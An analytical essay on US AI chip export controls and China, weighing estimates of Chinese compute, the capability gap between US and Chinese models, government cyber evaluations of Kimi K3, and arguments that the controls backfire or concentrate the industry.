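A server with eight H200s has a total processing performance of about 126,000, or about 1% of the 12 million at which remote access for a Chinese company requires a licence. It draws around 12 kilowatts, so it can run in an ordinary server room without a new power line that would attract attention. Resellers handle servers like this every day, so small purchases by Chinese military units are hard to stop.

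The US government can't withhold the leading open-weight models, because Chinese companies make them and anyone can download them. A Chinese laboratory can run K3 slowly on two smuggled H200 servers, and it may not need smuggled chips if it has legally bought H20s or Ascends.

The licence threshold, about 330 B200s, is also enough to run a fairly large service. If each chip generated the 2,327 tokens a second that Nvidia reported for each Blackwell chip in its GB200 system, 330 chips could serve DeepSeek-R1 to about 64,000 people at once, or more than six million daily users on the assumptions above. They could serve K3 to perhaps two million daily users.

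Export controls affect how much AI work gets done more than they affect access to a model. Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions in July 2026 because it was short of compute, according to Yicai, even though it had built the best open-weight model in the world. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people needs more servers than it could smuggle in one at a time, and it needs still more as agents replace simple chat.

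How much computing power a small organisation has can also affect what it can do. A cyber unit with eight H200s could run about 11 coding agents at the benchmark's speed, while one with a rack of 72 GB300s could run more than 4,000. Both could use the same downloaded model, but the second unit could search far more software for weaknesses in a day. Limiting the supply of new chips therefore still restricts inference by reducing how many copies of a model can work at once.

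## Have export controls changed who can build advanced AI?

Export controls have made it slower and more expensive to build advanced AI in China, but dozens of Chinese companies still build it. Supporters argue that the controls reduced China's compute, that the shortage slowed Chinese models, and that slower models hold back China's military. There is good evidence that China has less compute than it would have without the controls. The evidence that this slowed its models is mixed, and very little is known about the military effect.

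### Did the controls reduce China's compute?

Export controls did little in their first year. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, US officials expected the October 2022 rules to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They did not know that Nvidia could slow the links on its existing chips by blowing tiny fuses, a technique it normally used to work around manufacturing defects. This let Nvidia offer a legal chip, the A800, almost at once. The legal chips were so good that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the thresholds until October 2023.

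China's position has worsened since the days when it provided 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or 7–13% including smuggled chips.

Huawei has not filled the gap left by export controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire's central estimate was that Huawei would make 400,000 accelerators in 2025 and a million in 2026. Even in a case he called very aggressive, with 800,000 in 2025 and two million in 2026, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Later production estimates from Epoch AI are well above his central case but still put Huawei's computing power below 4% of Nvidia's in 2026.

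The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, is more pessimistic about China's output, expecting Chinese companies to make only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in favour of controls, gives the underlying figures as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch's estimate for Huawei is more than twice the top of that range, but still only about 5% of IFP's US total.

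IFP also estimates that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China. It estimates that the ratio would fall below four if Nvidia could sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China. The lower figure assumes that Beijing would let the chips in, which looks doubtful after it blocked most of the H200s.

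China's former share of Nvidia's sales gives a rough idea of how much computing power the country lost to export controls. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025, Google's and Amazon's chips account for about 5 million and other designers' for perhaps another million, which leaves 14 million for Nvidia. If China had kept buying 20–25% of Nvidia's output, it would have got 2.8 to 3.5 million H100e. It actually had about 1.9 million, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips. By this estimate, the controls cut the computing power inside China by between a third and a half. Chinese companies also rent perhaps a million H100e abroad, which would make up for most or all of the loss.

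China might have fallen behind even without controls. US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spent so little mainly because they couldn't get chips, but money was scarcer in China too. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese state funding, so they exaggerate the difference.

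The compute that China builds for itself is expensive. Huawei's Horinger data centre, with 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), cost $6.4 billion and draws 170 megawatts, or about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A site with Nvidia's GB200s would draw 0.8 kilowatts per H100e and cost up to $41,000 per H100e, based on Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. Horinger is about as large as the world's biggest AI data centre was in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the size of the biggest data centre has doubled every seven months since then.

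### How far behind are Chinese models?

Recent estimates of the gap between the best US and Chinese models look inconsistent, partly because some are in months and others in percentages. Epoch AI uses its index of general capability, while CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap has almost closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts see the gap shrinking. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, also reports that it is shrinking.

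| Estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford HAI | Report of April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

Gaps between AI models are better measured in months than in percentages, because a percentage depends on where a test's scale starts and a small one can represent a long delay. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, 6% below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8, higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, in April, more than seven months earlier.

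Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with US models in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a website's users see. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, wrote that China had caught up. This was an overstatement, because K3 still trailed the two newest US models on the broader ranking he cited, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was only 13th on Agent Arena in November.

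The best estimates of the overall gap are probably Epoch AI's average of four months for open-weight models in 2026 and CAISI's eight months. The gap may grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs.

### Did the shortage slow them down?

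Chinese developers say export controls have changed who can build advanced AI. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that a lack of compute was the only thing keeping China's top labs from catching up. Bloomberg has not verified the transcript. But Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated that his remarks had been reported online, which suggests that he made at least some of them. Liang was asking for billions of dollars, so he had a reason to stress his need for hardware, but DeepSeek gave the same explanation in its technical paper for V3.2, where it had less to gain.

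A simple calculation shows how much a shortage might matter. CSIS cites estimates that the compute available for AI grows 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms add another factor of three, so "effective" compute grows about 13.8-fold. A developer with equally good algorithms but only 1/*k* of the leader's compute would then trail by

lag in years = ln *k* / ln 13.8.

A developer with half the compute lags by about three months, and one with a tenth of the compute lags by ten and a half months. If the controls cut China's compute by between a third and a half, they would account for two to three months of the gap. Individual Chinese labs may have lost more, because the country's chips are spread over many developers.

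Kimi K3 does not fit this formula well. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that its main training phase took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as another Chinese developer. That is about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so the formula would put K3 almost a year and a half behind, but the actual lag was a few months. The comparison is rough because it leaves out K3's later training, but Moonshot evidently found other ways to make up for a lack of compute.

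More efficient training is one way to build advanced AI with limited access to chips. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, and CSIS judged the company's models of early 2025 broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024. US export rules may have encouraged DeepSeek's methods, many of which reduce communication between chips, because the H800 chips it used had slower links. But DeepSeek was not short of hardware by Chinese standards. Its parent company had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls. SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips and that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on servers. US labs can also use DeepSeek's published methods on far more chips.

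Meituan, a food-delivery company, has gone further and trained a large model without Nvidia. After DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, the Berkeley researcher Ritwik Gupta predicted that someone would succeed in time, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Less than a year later, Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. By a standard rule, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters at a time and learned from 35 trillion tokens, which gives

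6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider Meituan's account plausible, but LongCat performs far below the leading models. They estimate that K3's main training phase would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs and could in theory take five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. They also note that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

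Training a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, lets a developer benefit from computing power it never had. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. If Chinese labs depend on this method, US developers could slow them by detecting and blocking the accounts they use, without a change to the chip rules. A lab that only distils will also find it hard to overtake the model it copies.

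Chinese labs have also used Nvidia chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. Alibaba and ByteDance rented them abroad, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek used banned H100s for R1. The quality of these labs' models is evidence that they got around the controls, but poor evidence that compute doesn't matter, since the companies went to great trouble and expense to get it. Stricter enforcement from the start would probably have slowed them more.

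The controls have not reduced the number of Chinese developers. Gul (*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while the US frontier consists largely of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled almost a fifth of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul sees this variety as a strength because China would stay near the frontier even if one or two companies failed. However, having so many developers also divides scarce chips among them, which makes very large training runs harder.

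### What is known about the military effect?

The best available measurements cover what models can do in cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by the British and US governments' AI institutes.

In one test, models attacked a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best US models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best US models. In the other test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best US models gained full control in about 20 cases, and K3 in none.

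A Chinese military unit that relied on K3 would therefore have a weaker tool than a US unit with the best American model. But the tests don't show how much of that difference comes from export controls, or whether the Chinese military uses K3. The simulated network also had no active defenders. Still, K3's single success means it can already attack small, poorly protected networks by itself, and anyone can download it.

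Feith cites Israel's strikes on Iranian commanders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian bombers to show why military AI matters. These are good reasons for a government to want it, but they don't show how much the export controls have held China back. Outsiders know too little about the Chinese military's AI systems to measure that.

Supporters can fairly reply that a government should not wait for a war to find out. The case for controls then depends on a judgement about risk, and their drawbacks matter more.

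### Do the controls backfire?

Critics argue that the controls build up Huawei, cost US companies money they could spend on research, and drive other countries to Chinese suppliers.

Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Among its suppliers, SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production five-fold in two years, and the memory maker CXMT has signed a $7 billion contract with ByteDance. American Affairs (2026) argues that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment are growing too. The newsletter Geopolitechs warns that Nvidia could be shut out of China even if Washington relaxed its rules, because customers and programmers would have become used to a Chinese system.

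Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. That shows China would have built a chip industry anyway. But the controls may still have sped it up, because Chinese buyers who would have chosen Nvidia are now funding Huawei's next generation of chips.

Beijing held back purchases of both the H20 and the H200 after Washington had agreed to license them, which is better evidence against the critics. McGuire saw the refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. But Beijing also restricted the H200, a much better chip, so protecting Chinese suppliers now seems the more likely motive. Officials may also have been holding out for Blackwells, as Feith suggests.

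The critics' argument also depends on the type of control. Restrictions on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many it can make. A government could relax the chip restrictions and keep those on equipment. Huawei currently has enough customers but too little memory and factory capacity, so extra demand raises its revenue more than its output.

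US companies' losses have been small compared with their growth. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 was about 2% of its revenue in the year to January 2026. Future losses could be larger. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. At the H200's 2025 price, these would bring in $22–30 billion, a quarter of which would go to the US government. Those sales did not happen, mainly because Beijing prevented them. Nvidia can also sell to other buyers while chips are scarce, so the controls probably haven't left it short of money for research.

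Other countries show little sign so far of turning to Chinese chips. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI data centre abroad. He calculated that the 35,000 GB300s the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates had half the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

The critics have a better case about models. Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad, and a country that resents US licensing has one more reason to adopt them. But most foreign users will run them on American chips. If Huawei's production grows as planned, it may be able to sell foreign governments a full Chinese system after 2030, and their experience of US rules until then could affect whether they buy it.

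### Why are US companies so dominant?

Export rules explain only a small part of the five hyperscalers' 71% share of the world's compute. If Chinese companies had bought the extra 0.9 to 1.6 million H100e in the estimate above, and every other buyer had received proportionally less, the hyperscalers' share would have been about 65–68%. This may overstate the effect, because Chinese companies might not have been able to afford that many chips.

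Export controls explain even less about the differences between US companies. A start-up in Texas needs no export licence to buy accelerators for a data centre in Texas. It does need capital, and data centres cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt, so very few companies can build at the scale of Microsoft or Google. The hyperscalers can pay from the profits of their existing businesses or borrow cheaply against them.

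Supply contracts reinforce this advantage. Chipmakers and memory suppliers have limited capacity, and they can plan more safely around a customer that commits billions of dollars years ahead. A smaller company may need a larger one to guarantee its payments, as Google did for Fluidstack. Google and Amazon have a further advantage because their in-house chips are cheaper.

Access to electricity also affects who can build advanced AI, but mostly within the United States. A company with land and a grid connection can install chips while competitors without them wait. Electricity can't explain the American lead over China, since McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation.

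Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributes, and Epoch AI's ownership data records only the shares. Chinese developers face a much worse shortage of chips, yet the ability to build competitive models is spread more widely in China, so a shortage of accelerators does not by itself leave a country with only a few leading developers.

Export rules could contribute more to concentration from now on, because the November 2026 rule requires US companies' competitors in Malaysia and four other countries to get a licence but exempts US companies. The hyperscalers had reached their 71% share almost a year before US companies had that advantage.
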